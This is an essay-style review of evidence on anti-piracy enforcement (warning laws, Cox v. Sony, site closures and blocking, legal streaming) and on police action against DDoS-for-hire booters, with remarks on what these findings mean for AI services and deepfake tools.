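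Savelkoul also found a drawback. After the law, French buyers concentrated on a narrower range of genres and styles. He suggests that people had used piracy to sample unfamiliar music, and that they chose safer music when they had to pay. Lesser-known artists therefore lost some exposure, which may explain why their sales rose less. His data cover only a few years and leave out concerts, where those artists might have earned more from fans who first heard them for free. Streaming subscriptions now let people sample music legally, so a similar law might not narrow their tastes today.

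Cinemas don't appear to have gained from such laws. In *Graduated response policies to digital piracy*, McKenzie (2017) studied six countries that had adopted warning schemes and related policies, and found no compelling evidence that box office revenue rose in any of them. His sample contained 6,083 films released between 2005 and 2013, with ten other countries for comparison, according to TorrentFreak. Box office revenue isn't a very good test of whether piracy fell, because someone who stops downloading films may rent or stream them at home instead of going to the cinema. But the finding counts against the film industry's hope that warnings would bring in more money.

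### Warning schemes in other countries

By 2013 New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and the UK had passed graduated response laws. Private agreements between copyright owners and internet providers had created schemes in Ireland and the United States. Giblin reviewed these six schemes and France's, and found "no evidence demonstrating a causal connection" between graduated response and reduced infringement.

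Some of the laws were barely put into practice. Taiwan required internet providers to tell customers that they would lose service after three infringements, but didn't require providers to cut anyone off. Giblin found no report of anyone losing access. The UK passed its law in 2010 and hoped to cut infringement by 75 per cent. Three years later it hadn't sent any warnings, largely because of arguments over who would pay.

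Ireland's largest internet provider, Eircom, settled a lawsuit from record companies by agreeing to warn its customers. By December 2011 it had reportedly sent 29,000 letters, and about 100 customers had reached the stage where they would lose access for a week. It had also accused 391 customers by mistake. No other provider had joined the scheme, so customers who disliked it could switch.

The IFPI, which represents the record industry, disagreed with Giblin's assessment and said that graduated response schemes had "been effective where they have been introduced". Its best-known example was South Korea, which had issued 468,446 warnings and takedown notices by the end of 2012. The country's music market grew by 65 per cent between 2007 and 2011, but the growth started before the warning scheme began in July 2009. South Korea had also introduced other measures against piracy, legal services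 were expanding, and Korean pop was becoming popular across Asia. The IFPI credited the law with helping to revive Korean pop too, but offered no evidence.

New Zealand provides better evidence, which suggests Giblin's conclusion was somewhat too harsh. Researchers at the University of Waikato measured traffic at one internet provider before and after the country's law took effect in September 2011. File-sharing traffic and the number of people sharing files both fell by at least half. A year later, traffic had partly recovered but was still well below its level before the law.

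As in Sweden, people who seemed to have stopped sharing files may have hidden it instead. Encrypted web traffic increased enormously over the year, and the Waikato researchers suspected that some customers were renting computers abroad to share files for them and send back the results encrypted. In the months after the law took effect, the use of tools for avoiding detection initially rose less than file sharing fell, so piracy may really have declined. But the researchers studied only one provider and had no comparison country, and the number of legal music services in New Zealand doubled soon after the law began. They said they had found only a correlation.

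New Zealand also charged copyright owners NZ$25 for each notice, which covered part of the internet provider's expenses. The music industry sent 2,766 notices in the first eight months. The film industry had lobbied hard for the law, but refused to send any notices at that price and asked the government to cut the fee to a few cents or abolish it. In France, where owners paid only for their own investigations, the agency sent an average of about 59,000 first warnings a month, more than ten times New Zealand's rate per person. Sending a warning costs more than copying a song, so the number of warnings depended heavily on who paid for them.

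## American internet providers as enforcers: the Copyright Alert System and Cox v. Sony

After giving up its mass lawsuits against file sharers in 2008, the American record industry turned to their internet providers. A provider can punish people easily because it can identify the customer behind an internet address, send warnings automatically, and slow or cut a connection without going to court. But it loses money when a customer leaves, so it needs a reason to punish anyone.

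The music and film industries first tried a private agreement. In 2011 their trade groups reached a deal with five large providers: AT&T, Cablevision, Comcast, Time Warner Cable and Verizon. Andrew Cuomo, as New York's attorney general, had got the two sides talking, "presumably under threat of legal action", according to Copyright and Technology's *Copyright Alert System Shuts Down* (2017). The resulting Copyright Alert System began in February 2013 without several other large providers, including Charter, CenturyLink and Cox.

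### Six warnings

MarkMonitor, a company working for copyright owners, looked for people sharing files and sent their internet addresses to the providers. Each provider then alerted its customers without identifying them to the copyright owners. The first two alerts were purely educational, and the next two required the customer to acknowledge them. The fifth and sixth brought a penalty chosen by the provider, such as a temporarily slower connection, a mandatory video about copyright, or a notice that stayed in the customer's web browser until they phoned. Only Cablevision, the smallest of the five providers, suspended anyone's service, and only for 24 hours after the sixth alert. After that, no provider took further action.

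The scheme reached far more people than the lawsuits had. The Center for Copyright Information, which ran it, reported 1.3 million alerts in the first ten months in *CCI Provides First Copyright Alert System Progress Report Highlighting Initial Accomplishments* (2014). That is about 260 times the number of file sharers the record industry had pursued per year. But the worst penalty was a day offline, whereas a typical settlement had cost $3,000.

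### Did the alerts work?

Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of how much piracy the alerts prevented. McKenzie's box office data ended in 2013, too early to be much use in judging this scheme.

In a survey commissioned by the Center, most users said they would stop infringing as soon as they got an alert. The Center's own figures suggest that many people didn't. Copyright and Technology's *Copyright Alert System Releases First Year Results* (2014) reports that 72 per cent of alerts were at the first two steps, 20 per cent at the next two and 8 per cent at the last two. That is about 28 alerts at the middle two steps for every 100 at the first two, which is the ratio we'd expect if 53 per cent of the customers who got one alert went on to get another (53 per cent of 53 per cent is 28 per cent).

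This is a rough estimate, since the chance of another alert probably varied from step to step. But it implies that file sharing continued on about half the accounts that received an alert. On the other half, people may have stopped, or MarkMonitor may not have caught them again.

Repeat warnings were much rarer in France, and Copyright and Technology infers that the heavier French penalties deterred more people. But the difference may instead reflect how closely each scheme monitored people.

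Alerts may have made the risk of getting caught seem more real to the people who received them. Of 107 students whom Depoorter and Van Hiel surveyed in 2014, seven had received an alert. Three of those seven put the risk at 1 in 100, while only 8 per cent of the other students did. The researchers acknowledge that seven people are too few to rely on.

The alerts were milder than the mass lawsuits, but they don't seem to have won copyright owners much goodwill. Students who read about the alerts thought the music industry's policy was almost as unjust as students who read about the lawsuits did. Depoorter and Van Hiel think people resent their own internet provider helping to monitor them.

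Customers could ask an independent arbitrator to review an alert. According to Information Today, this cost $35, refunded if they won. Only 265 customers asked for a review, and 47 won, mostly by showing that somebody else had used their connection without permission. The Center pointed out that the reviews had found no case in which MarkMonitor wrongly identified a file as pirated. But few people would bother to pay $35 to contest a temporary slowdown, so the small number of challenges is weak evidence that the alerts reached the right people. EFF complained that the Center hadn't disclosed what penalties the providers imposed.

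The scheme closed in January 2017. Scott (2017), in *Media Industry Opts to Pull the Plug on Copyright Alert System*, reported that the scheme was not equipped to deal with hardcore repeat infringers. Anyone willing to put up with six alerts could carry on copying. Copyright and Technology suggests that copyright owners had also found a better way to put pressure on providers. In December 2015, the music publisher BMG had won $25 million in damages in a lawsuit against Cox.

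### One customer cut off for every 5,100 notices

The BMG case depended on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that the record industry had used to demand file sharers' names. The law also gives internet providers a "safe harbor" from liability for their customers' copying. To qualify, a provider must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of cutting off repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances." The law doesn't define "repeat infringer" or "appropriate circumstances."

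Cox had a thirteen-strike policy. It did nothing about the first complaint against a customer, then moved from email warnings to temporary suspensions. It limited how many accounts it suspended each day and eventually accepted no more than 600 notices a day from the record industry. If Cox cut a customer off and later let them back, the count started again. Sunstein's *Cox Communications Makes Its Mark as the First Major Cable Provider* quotes an email in which an executive told staff they could reactivate such customers and called this "an unwritten semi-policy". The courts held that Cox didn't qualify for the safe harbor.

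Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018 over copying in 2013 and 2014. According to the appeals court's opinion, which appears in the Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices on behalf of the record industry during the period in dispute. In that period, Cox cut off 32 customers for breaking its rules on acceptable use, or about one for every 5,100 notices, and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills.

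One heavy sharer could generate many notices, so a repeat infringer's chance of losing service was higher than 1 in 5,100. But Cox cut off many customers for unpaid bills, which shows that it could punish customers on a large scale when it had a financial reason to. In one email, an employee predicted that a customer would "likely fail again" but proposed giving him another chance, noting that he "pays 317.63 a month". Cutting him off would have cost Cox about $3,800 a year in revenue.

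In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded the music companies $1 billion. The award was about $6,100 per notice, or 19 months of that customer's payments. A provider that expected to pay that much for each notice it ignored would have had good reason to cut off even its most valuable customers. It might also have cut off whole households because of one teenager, the kind of overreaction Katyal warned about in 2001.

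In February 2024 the appeals court threw out the $1 billion award and ordered a new trial on damages, because it rejected one of the jury's two grounds for liability, vicarious infringement. That ground requires a company to profit directly from the copying, and Cox charged the same monthly fee whether or not its customers infringed. The court upheld the other ground, contributory infringement, holding that Cox could be liable for continuing to serve particular customers when it knew they would infringe again.

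### Knowing about infringement is not enough

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision too. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains the test in Justice Thomas's opinion for seven of them: contributory infringement requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove in only two ways.

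One is to show that the company induced the infringement. In 2005 the Court held Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software, liable on this ground because it had taken active steps to encourage copying, such as marketing its software to Napster's users. The other is to show that the company's service is tailored to infringement, meaning it has no substantial lawful use. This part of the test comes from a 1984 case in which Sony was the defendant. The Court ruled that Sony was not liable for selling its Betamax video recorder, because people could lawfully use it to tape a television programme and watch it later.

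Cox had not promoted piracy, and internet access has many lawful uses. Cox therefore was not liable, even if it knew that particular customers were infringing and kept serving them.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to ruling out every other ground for liability. She argued that the Court's earlier cases had left room for claims of aiding and abetting, or intentionally helping someone else commit a wrong. The appeals court had given the example of lending a friend a hammer, which becomes a crime if the lender knows the friend will use it to break into a cash machine. Sotomayor thought Cox lacked the necessary intent, partly because it could identify only a connection, which a household or a coffee shop might share. Under her approach, a provider that deliberately helped a known pirate could still be liable.

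### Why punish a paying customer?

The ruling removed most of the legal pressure on providers to act against file sharers. Sotomayor warned that they no longer face "any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to comply with the 1998 law. The majority replied that the safe harbor is only a defence and doesn't make anyone liable, but a provider that nobody can successfully sue doesn't need a defence. According to the National Law Review, Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would do nothing under such a rule.

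Providers still face some pressure. *Supreme Court Reverses Fourth Circuit in $1 Billion Copyright Case*, by the law firm Baker Botts, advises them to keep their policies on repeat infringers, because dropping those policies could support other legal claims or prompt Congress to act. These risks are real but much less definite than having to pay $6,100 per notice.

Competition can make providers more reluctant to punish customers. In June 2017, a reader commenting on Copyright and Technology's article about the end of the alerts said that Cablevision had just cut off his service for 24 hours, giving him more reason to switch to Fios, Verizon's rival service. One customer's complaint is weak evidence, and the appeals court found no evidence that anyone had chosen Cox because it was lenient. But even a provider that doesn't fear its rivals loses a customer's fees when it cuts that customer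 off. A rule that applied to every provider would at least stop customers from escaping punishment by switching.

Congress could create such a rule. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could define contributory infringement more broadly or make some of the safe harbor's conditions compulsory. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a guest post on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, says that copyright owners will probably ask for legislation but that Congress is unlikely to satisfy all the major interest groups.

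We don't know how much piracy providers would prevent, even if they had a strong incentive to punish file sharers. Cox gave the court data and said they showed that each step of its policy reduced repeat infringement. These figures are hard to interpret for the same reason as the French ones.

### What the ruling means for AI services

The *Cox* copyright ruling applies to more than internet providers. The Congressional Research Service says it will generally make it harder to hold AI companies liable when their users infringe copyright. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* also lists generative AI services among those the ruling may affect. Within two days of the decision, the social network X had cited it in its own dispute with music publishers.

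Suppose people use a general-purpose image generator to make pictures of a film studio's cartoon characters. Under the *Cox* test, the studio couldn't prove contributory infringement just by showing that the company that runs the generator knew about this. It would have to show that the company encouraged the copying, perhaps in its advertising, or that the generator had no substantial lawful use.

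The studio might have a better argument that the AI company itself infringed. Cox only carried files between its customers and other people, whereas an AI company's computers produce the picture. If a court decided that the company had made the copy, the studio wouldn't need to prove contributory infringement. *Cox* doesn't settle who makes the copy, or whether companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission.

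The ruling also does not decide who is liable for sexual deepfakes. Victims mainly complain of harm to themselves, not lost control over a copyrighted work, and the suits against AI image services rely largely on laws other than copyright. If legislators or judges borrowed the *Cox* test for those cases, an app that could only be used to undress people in photographs would fail it. A general-purpose image model would probably pass, even if its maker knew that some customers used it to make sexual deepfakes.

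## Closing and blocking pirate sites, and the rise of legal streaming

Some measures aim to reduce piracy without punishing users. Police can close pirate sites, and courts can order internet providers to block them, so that copying takes more effort. Film and music companies can also make legal copies easier to get. In the earlier model, closures and blocks raise c, the cost of the act. A good legal service reduces b, because people gain less from a pirated film when they can easily watch it legally.

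### Megaupload

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a site where people could store large files and share links to them. It held 25 million gigabytes of files and at its peak accounted for about 4 per cent of the world's internet traffic. According to the American indictment, it paid people who uploaded popular files, and 90 per cent of its 66.6 million registered users had never stored anything there. On 19 January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut it down and seized its servers. Police arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom, in a dawn raid on his home in New Zealand.

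Because the closure affected every country at once, Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared countries where many people had used Megaupload with countries where few had. In December 2011, 17 per cent of Spanish internet users visited Megaupload or its streaming site, compared with under 2 per cent of Americans. Three major film studios supplied weekly figures for digital sales and rentals in 12 countries. After the closure, sales rose more where Megaupload had been more popular, by roughly 2.5 to 3.3 per cent for each extra percentage point of users. Danaher and Smith calculate that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks.

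They found no such pattern in January 2013, so the rise probably wasn't seasonal. Its size is less certain, because most of the relationship comes from France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico, which made up only 6 per cent of the digital sales in the data. The US made up 63 per cent, and the calculation assumes that American users responded as strongly as Spanish ones. Digital channels also accounted for only about 7 per cent of worldwide spending on films.

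The study measured sales rather than piracy. *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2014) reports that other researchers found that the missing files quickly reappeared elsewhere. But some users may have bought a film because they didn't want to look for a new site.

The closure also frightened Megaupload's rivals. Within days, FileSonic and FileServe stopped letting people download files that somebody else had uploaded. Part of the rise in sales may therefore have come from how the operators of other sites reacted to the closure. These operators were much easier to deter than file sharers, because there were few of them and they had just seen a competitor arrested.

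Cinemas may have gained less from the closure of Megaupload. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) used the weekend takings of 308 films in 14 countries to compare films that had been available on Megaupload with films that hadn't. After the closure, the films that had opened most widely seemed to gain, while those that had opened in few cinemas seemed to lose. The researchers suggest that pirates recommend films to friends, which matters most for films with little advertising. Savelkoul similarly found that lesser-known musicians gained least from the French warning law.

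But these estimates are too rough to rely on. They imply that closing one pirate site reduced the average affected film's weekend takings by two-thirds, which is hard to believe. Peukert and colleagues put the gain for wide releases at 273 per cent, with a margin of error from 47 to 843 per cent. That gain is relative to medium-sized releases, which appeared to lose half their takings. Compared with wide releases that hadn't been on Megaupload, the estimated gain is about 82 per cent. Only 5.5 per cent of the weekend figures date from after the closure, which helps explain why the results are so imprecise.

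### How quickly kino.to's users moved

Seven months before Megaupload closed, German police raided kino.to, which received 79 per cent of visits to pirate video-streaming sites in Germany. Courts later sentenced six of its managers to up to four and a half years in prison. Kino.to organised links to films on cyberlockers and, unlike Megaupload, stored hardly any itself, so nearly all the films stayed online after the raid.

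*Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) used the browsing records of 20,000 people from all of 2011, 5,000 each in Germany, France, Italy and the UK. Using difference-in-differences, it found that kino.to's users cut their visits to pirate video sites by 27 per cent after the site was shut down. The fall would have been far larger if nobody had moved to another site.

In the first four weeks after the raid, a rival site, movie2k.to, went from about 10 to 55 per cent of visits. Then a new site, kinoX.to, opened and immediately took 20 per cent. After eight weeks, the two sites had about a third of visits each, and 17 smaller ones shared the rest. Total visits began to recover in the fifth week and were almost back to their old level by the end of the year. Police would have had to close several sites at once to repeat the raid's initial effect.

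Aguiar and colleagues estimate that German piracy fell by 4.5 per cent overall. This figure is easy to misread because it averages the proportional changes of all 5,000 Germans in the sample. About 78 per cent of them hadn't visited any pirate video site that year before the raid, so they had no visits to give up.

Switching to another pirate site took some effort. Before the raid, 57 per cent of kino.to's users had used no other pirate video site. After the raid, these users increased their visits to other pirate sites less than people who already knew an alternative, and they visited cinema websites slightly more often. But the study found no sign that kino.to's users turned to legal online video or DVDs. The legal choice online was limited. Netflix reached Germany only in 2014, and late that year iTunes offered Germans 11,600 films, compared with about 20,000 on kino.to.

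News of the raid may even have drawn new people to pirate sites. Among Germans who had never used kino.to, those who read about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 per cent more than those who didn't. The increase came mainly from readers of articles that named other pirate sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Articles warning of prosecution seemed to have the opposite effect, but this could be due to chance. Only 100 people in this group read any of the articles, and someone who opens a story about a pirate site may already be thinking of using one. Of the articles that people in the sample read, 46 per cent mentioned alternative sites, while only 11 per cent warned of legal trouble.

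The publicity may also have taught people the law. Peukert and colleagues report that the share of Germans who thought it was legal to watch films through linking sites fell from 24 per cent in 2010 to 12 per cent in 2012. They connect this drop to Megaupload's closure, but the kino.to raid and the first trials also came between the two surveys.

### Blocking one site or fifty-three

A block is easier to arrange than a raid because it doesn't need help from the country where the site is based. The site stays online, but internet providers stop connecting their customers to it. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocking by the six largest British providers, which had 98 per cent of the market. Courts ordered them to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November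 2014.

The blocks affected the whole country, so the researchers compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. A market-research company had recorded which sites volunteers visited, using software installed on their computers. For 2014 it supplied individual records for 24,620 people, but for the earlier rounds it supplied only averages for ten groups of users.

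They found that blocking The Pirate Bay alone sent its users to other pirate sites and to VPN services, but didn't increase their use of legal sites. The two larger rounds of blocking reduced total piracy and increased visits to paid streaming sites by 7 to 12 per cent among people who had used the blocked sites.

The table shows the heaviest users' average monthly visits to each kind of site in the three months before and after each block.

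| Block | Blocked sites | Other pirate sites | Paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | 231.2 → 11.7 | 95.6 → 114.6 | 2.7 → 2.0 |
| 19 sites, 2013 | 51.5 → 5.0 | 14.9 → 9.4 | 3.9 → 6.8 |
| 53 sites, 2014 | 84.7 → 15.6 | 179.2 → 62.1 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

Even in 2012, the heaviest users replaced less than a tenth of their lost visits to The Pirate Bay with extra visits to other pirate sites. Blocking one site may therefore have reduced piracy without increasing legal viewing. But some people probably visited copies of The Pirate Bay at new addresses, and the count may have missed those visits. A study of a similar block in the Netherlands found no lasting fall in total piracy.

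People picked for unusually heavy use tend to use less later anyway, which is a problem for all three rounds, as it was for the study of Kazaa's heaviest sharers. Checking that heavy and light users followed similar trends before the block doesn't rule this out, because the researchers sorted people by their average use over that same period. The tendency could exaggerate the fall in piracy. It doesn't so easily explain why heavy pirates began to use paid services more, so the rise in legal viewing is the more convincing result.

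The number of blocked sites may matter because users can easily move to another site they already know. If a user knows three of 20 popular pirate sites and a court blocks one, the user still has at least two. If the court blocks 15 at random, there is a 40 per cent chance that all three are gone, and if it blocks 19, the chance is 85 per cent. The user must then find an unfamiliar site, learn how it works and risk picking up a virus, and might decide that a paid service is less trouble. Danaher and colleagues' evidence pointed to this effort of finding and learning new sites, rather than to the other explanation they considered, that mass blocking makes enforcement look more serious.

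People have to make that effort only once, because after they find a site that works, another film is as easy to get as before. We therefore expect blocks to have a lasting effect only if courts keep blocking new sites, or if people get into the habit of using a legal service in the meantime. The British study followed people for just three months after each block, which is too short to tell.

The comparison between the rounds is also less clear because Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, only a few months before the order against The Pirate Bay. By 2013 and 2014, more people knew of a legal service worth switching to, so the 2012 block might have increased legal viewing if it had come two years later.

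The film industry has an interest in these findings. Much of this work comes from a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that receives gifts from Hollywood's trade association. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed the gifts in an earlier version of *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*. They said they had worked without outside control. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher said that once the centre gives him studio data for a project, he can publish his results whatever the outcome.

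### Taking the legal copy away

Danaher and colleagues argue that people will pay more for a product that is more convenient and reliable, so entertainment companies can compete with free pirated copies, though the companies often say they can't. Subscriptions also remove much of piracy's price advantage, because someone who already subscribes to Netflix or Spotify pays nothing extra for another film or song.

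When the American television network NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes, researchers compared piracy of those programmes with piracy of programmes from ABC, CBS and Fox, which had made no such change. Piracy of NBC's programmes rose, and the extra pirated downloads outnumbered the downloads iTunes had been selling. NBC returned to iTunes nine months later, and piracy fell, but by much less than it had risen.

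The likely explanation is that people had to learn how to pirate. Once they had, they could watch as many programmes as they liked, including some they wouldn't have bought, and many didn't go back to paying. The same one-off effort makes blocking work, but here it hurt the copyright owner. This suggests that legal services are better at keeping people from starting to pirate than at winning them back.

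Sales of NBC's DVDs on Amazon didn't noticeably change when its programmes left iTunes or when they came back. People who wanted to download a programme seem to have considered only other downloads as alternatives.

Aguiar and colleagues cite a study by Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel which found that Spotify significantly reduced music piracy. They also cite Dutch surveys in which the share of people who pirated music fell from 35 to 23 per cent between 2008 and 2012, while the share who pirated films and television rose from 11 to 18 per cent. The Dutch researchers attribute the difference to people's views of the price and availability of legal music and video. The timing fits this explanation, since legal music services improved before legal video services did. But faster connections were also making video easier to copy, so some of the rise in video piracy might have happened even with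 better legal services.

A legal service doesn't always reduce piracy. Another study that Aguiar and colleagues cite found that doing so would require offering films much earlier and at much lower prices than companies then did. Delays matter because pirates can supply a film in countries where it hasn't opened. Danaher and Waldfogel estimated that shortening the gap between a film's American and foreign premieres could raise its returns by at least 7 per cent.

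### Sanctions and streaming arrived together

Spotify was growing in Sweden when the 2009 law began to expose file sharers, and Netflix reached Britain just before the first of these three blocks. It is therefore hard to know how much of the fall in piracy was due to enforcement and how much to the legal services.

In some cases, it may be impossible to credit either blocking or legal streaming alone for a drop in piracy. Suppose pirated films are worth €10 a month to someone, and getting them takes €2 worth of effort. A legal service would be worth €15 but costs €8. Piracy leaves this person €8 better off and the legal service €7, so they pirate. If blocking adds another €2 of effort, piracy leaves them only €6 better off, and they subscribe. Without a legal service, they would keep pirating despite the blocking, because €6 is still better than nothing. The switch requires both, which may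 be why the kino.to raid, in a country with few good legal services, produced so few new paying customers.

Neither approach has come close to ending piracy. After more than 15 years of warnings, closures, blocks and expanding legal services, a quarter of French internet users still pirate, according to Arcom's latest survey. The survey doesn't show how many would do so if France had taken no action.

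Abusive acts have no comparable legal substitute. If the person in the example had no legal service to use, blocking would have to add more than €8 of effort, rather than €2, to make them stop. Closing or blocking a deepfake site may therefore deter a smaller share of committed users than closing or blocking a pirate film site, though it could still deter someone who was only curious.

Blocking tools for making sexual deepfakes would achieve its purpose if people stopped making them, whereas a film studio earns nothing from a pirate who just stops watching. In the 2014 round of blocking, the heaviest British users made about 186 fewer visits a month to pirate sites and only about two more to paid ones, though visits are a crude measure and part of the fall may have happened anyway.

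## Police action against cheap denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. People who lack the skill to launch one can pay a website, called a booter, to do it for them. A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month, and some booters offer unlimited attacks for about $20, so each extra attack is free. Most attacks last five to ten minutes. They can cut off a household's internet connection but rarely shut down a major site. Customers mostly want to knock opponents out of online games, though teenagers have also used booters to disrupt online exams. According to prosecutors cited by Krebs on Security, one booter, IPStresser, had more than two million registered users and launched 30 million attacks.

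Booters are more like deepfake tools than pirate sites are. Each attack harms a particular victim, and the customer relies on a ready-made tool that somebody else built and maintains. Booters also have no lawful substitute, so a fall in attacks can't be due to customers switching to a legal service, as some music pirates may have done with Spotify. But booters, like nudification apps, need web addresses and servers that police can seize, while a model on somebody's laptop doesn't.

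### Counting the attacks

Booters often use a trick called reflection. They send small requests to badly configured computers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so those computers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge run decoy computers that look usable for reflection. The decoys don't pass on the traffic, but they record each intended victim, so researchers can count attacks that nobody reports.

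Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used five years of these records and the running totals that many booters publish to impress customers. They modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and seasonal effects such as school holidays. They then found five periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, each of which closely matched a known event.

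| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man over the vDOS booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close the Webstresser booter and arrest its alleged operators (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| American court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
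| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers found the dips first and then looked for causes, so some of the matches may be coincidences. Their timeline lists a dozen events in this period, and about 30 per cent of dates fell within a month after one of them. If the five dips were unrelated to the events, we'd expect one or two to match by chance, but probably not all five.

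### Sentences and arrests

The evidence that sentences deterred people is weak. After the vDOS sentence, attacks fell by 37 per cent on Russian targets and 20 per cent on British ones, and hardly changed on American ones. If a British court had deterred people, we'd expect the largest fall in Britain. In April 2017, the operator of another booter, Titanium Stresser, got two years' detention. This was a heavier penalty than the suspended sentence in the vDOS case, but attacks did not fall significantly afterwards. The large dip in October 2018 coincided with other disruptions to the market.

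Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, interviewed nine people who ran booters and searched about 1.8 million chat messages. They found no discussion of sentencing in the chat channels. The operators rarely noticed court cases, and assumed that people who got caught had made mistakes that they, the operators, could avoid. Users thought they were too unimportant for the police to pursue. One wrote that the FBI had "no control over France".

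This evidence doesn't show much about the effect of severe punishment, because most of the sentences were fairly light. The three men behind Mirai avoided prison by cooperating with investigators, although one had to pay $8.6 million in compensation. The evidence is more consistent with the earlier point that a penalty has little effect on people who don't expect to receive it.

Arrests also seemed to achieve little. The researchers counted 45 arrests in five campaigns and found no significant change in attacks after three of the campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the arrests. But 34 of those 38 seem to have come from an international action against booter users in December 2016, when attacks were already unusually low because HackForums had closed its booter section less than six weeks earlier. The arrests may have helped keep attacks down until late January, but the model couldn't easily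 separate their effect from that of the closure.

### Closing many booters at once

Closures have a clearer effect, especially when they remove several booters at once. In December 2018 the FBI closed two of the three largest booters. Attacks fell by 49 per cent on American targets but by only 1 per cent on French ones, perhaps because French attackers used French-language booters. That difference makes it more likely that the closures caused the fall. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) also found a reduction, though a smaller one.

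Police tried again on a larger scale on 14 December 2022. They seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating, and arrested seven people. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared four sets of attack data and found that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent but recovered within about six weeks.

Some of that fall might have happened anyway. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four datasets also showed a significant drop in December 2021, when police made no such seizures. The 2022 drop appeared in all four, so the seizures probably contributed, but 20 to 40 per cent is best treated as an upper limit on their effect.

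Of the 48 booters, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours and most under nearly the same name, but their new addresses attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones. The number of attacks still recovered, probably because customers found other booters or other methods. New small booters opened, and the two largest, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived.

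On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. All 11 booters returned, half of them within 42 hours, and Vu and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of attacks. Nine of the 11 had already come back from the first seizure, so their operators were unusually committed and knew how to restore their sites. The second wave of seizures was also much smaller, and the sites that had returned after the first wave already had few visitors. This result therefore doesn't show that a second large wave would fail.

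Pessimists claim that sanctions work only briefly. These results support that claim more than the Swedish file-sharing law did, because here the police carried out their threat. But attacks recovered about three months before the second wave, so the recovery may be partly due to police having stopped closing sites. Police need evidence and court orders to seize a domain, which a booter can then replace for a few dollars.

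Cutting off payments may be harder to reverse. According to research that Collier and colleagues cite, only 11 per cent of customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin after PayPal stopped serving it. Most of those customers apparently found Bitcoin too much trouble, though vDOS probably remained profitable.

Closures may also have changed attitudes. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had set up fake booters before the first wave to attract customers whose usual site had disappeared. People who registered got a warning instead of an attack. Vu and colleagues report that HackForums users were more worried about arrest and less likely to describe booters as legal than five years earlier. Their study used a small number of posts, however, and the forum had banned the sale of booters, so its users may not be typical customers.

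Data on visits to the seized sites suggest that the police could trace most customers. Only about 2 per cent of the visits came through a public proxy or VPN, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

### Did adverts stop attacks growing in Britain?

The NCA also tried to reach people before they bought an attack. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it paid Google to show adverts to young people in the UK who searched for booters. The adverts warned them that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

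Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, indexing both to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the US. While the adverts ran, the American slope increased to 6.8 but the British one fell to −0.1. British attacks began to grow again after August, two months after the campaign ended.

The researchers suggest that the adverts kept newcomers out by correcting the belief that booters were harmless and effectively legal. In the earlier model, the adverts would then have raised m, the burden of guilt and disapproval, more than they raised the expected sanction. But an advert saying that an act is illegal could raise both, and the two effects can't be separated using the attack data.

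The British trend has other possible explanations. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, point out that the NCA was also visiting suspected users at home and inviting them to workshops. A teenager might well take a police visit more seriously than an advert. The visits alone may have caused the change, or the visits and adverts may have worked together.

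Court cases and closures are less likely than the adverts to explain the flatter trend. The vDOS sentence came just before the adverts began, but a three-week dip in attacks at the start of the campaign would make the later trend look steeper, not flatter. The Webstresser closure came near the end of the campaign and could have flattened the trend, but it reduced attacks on American targets more than on British ones.

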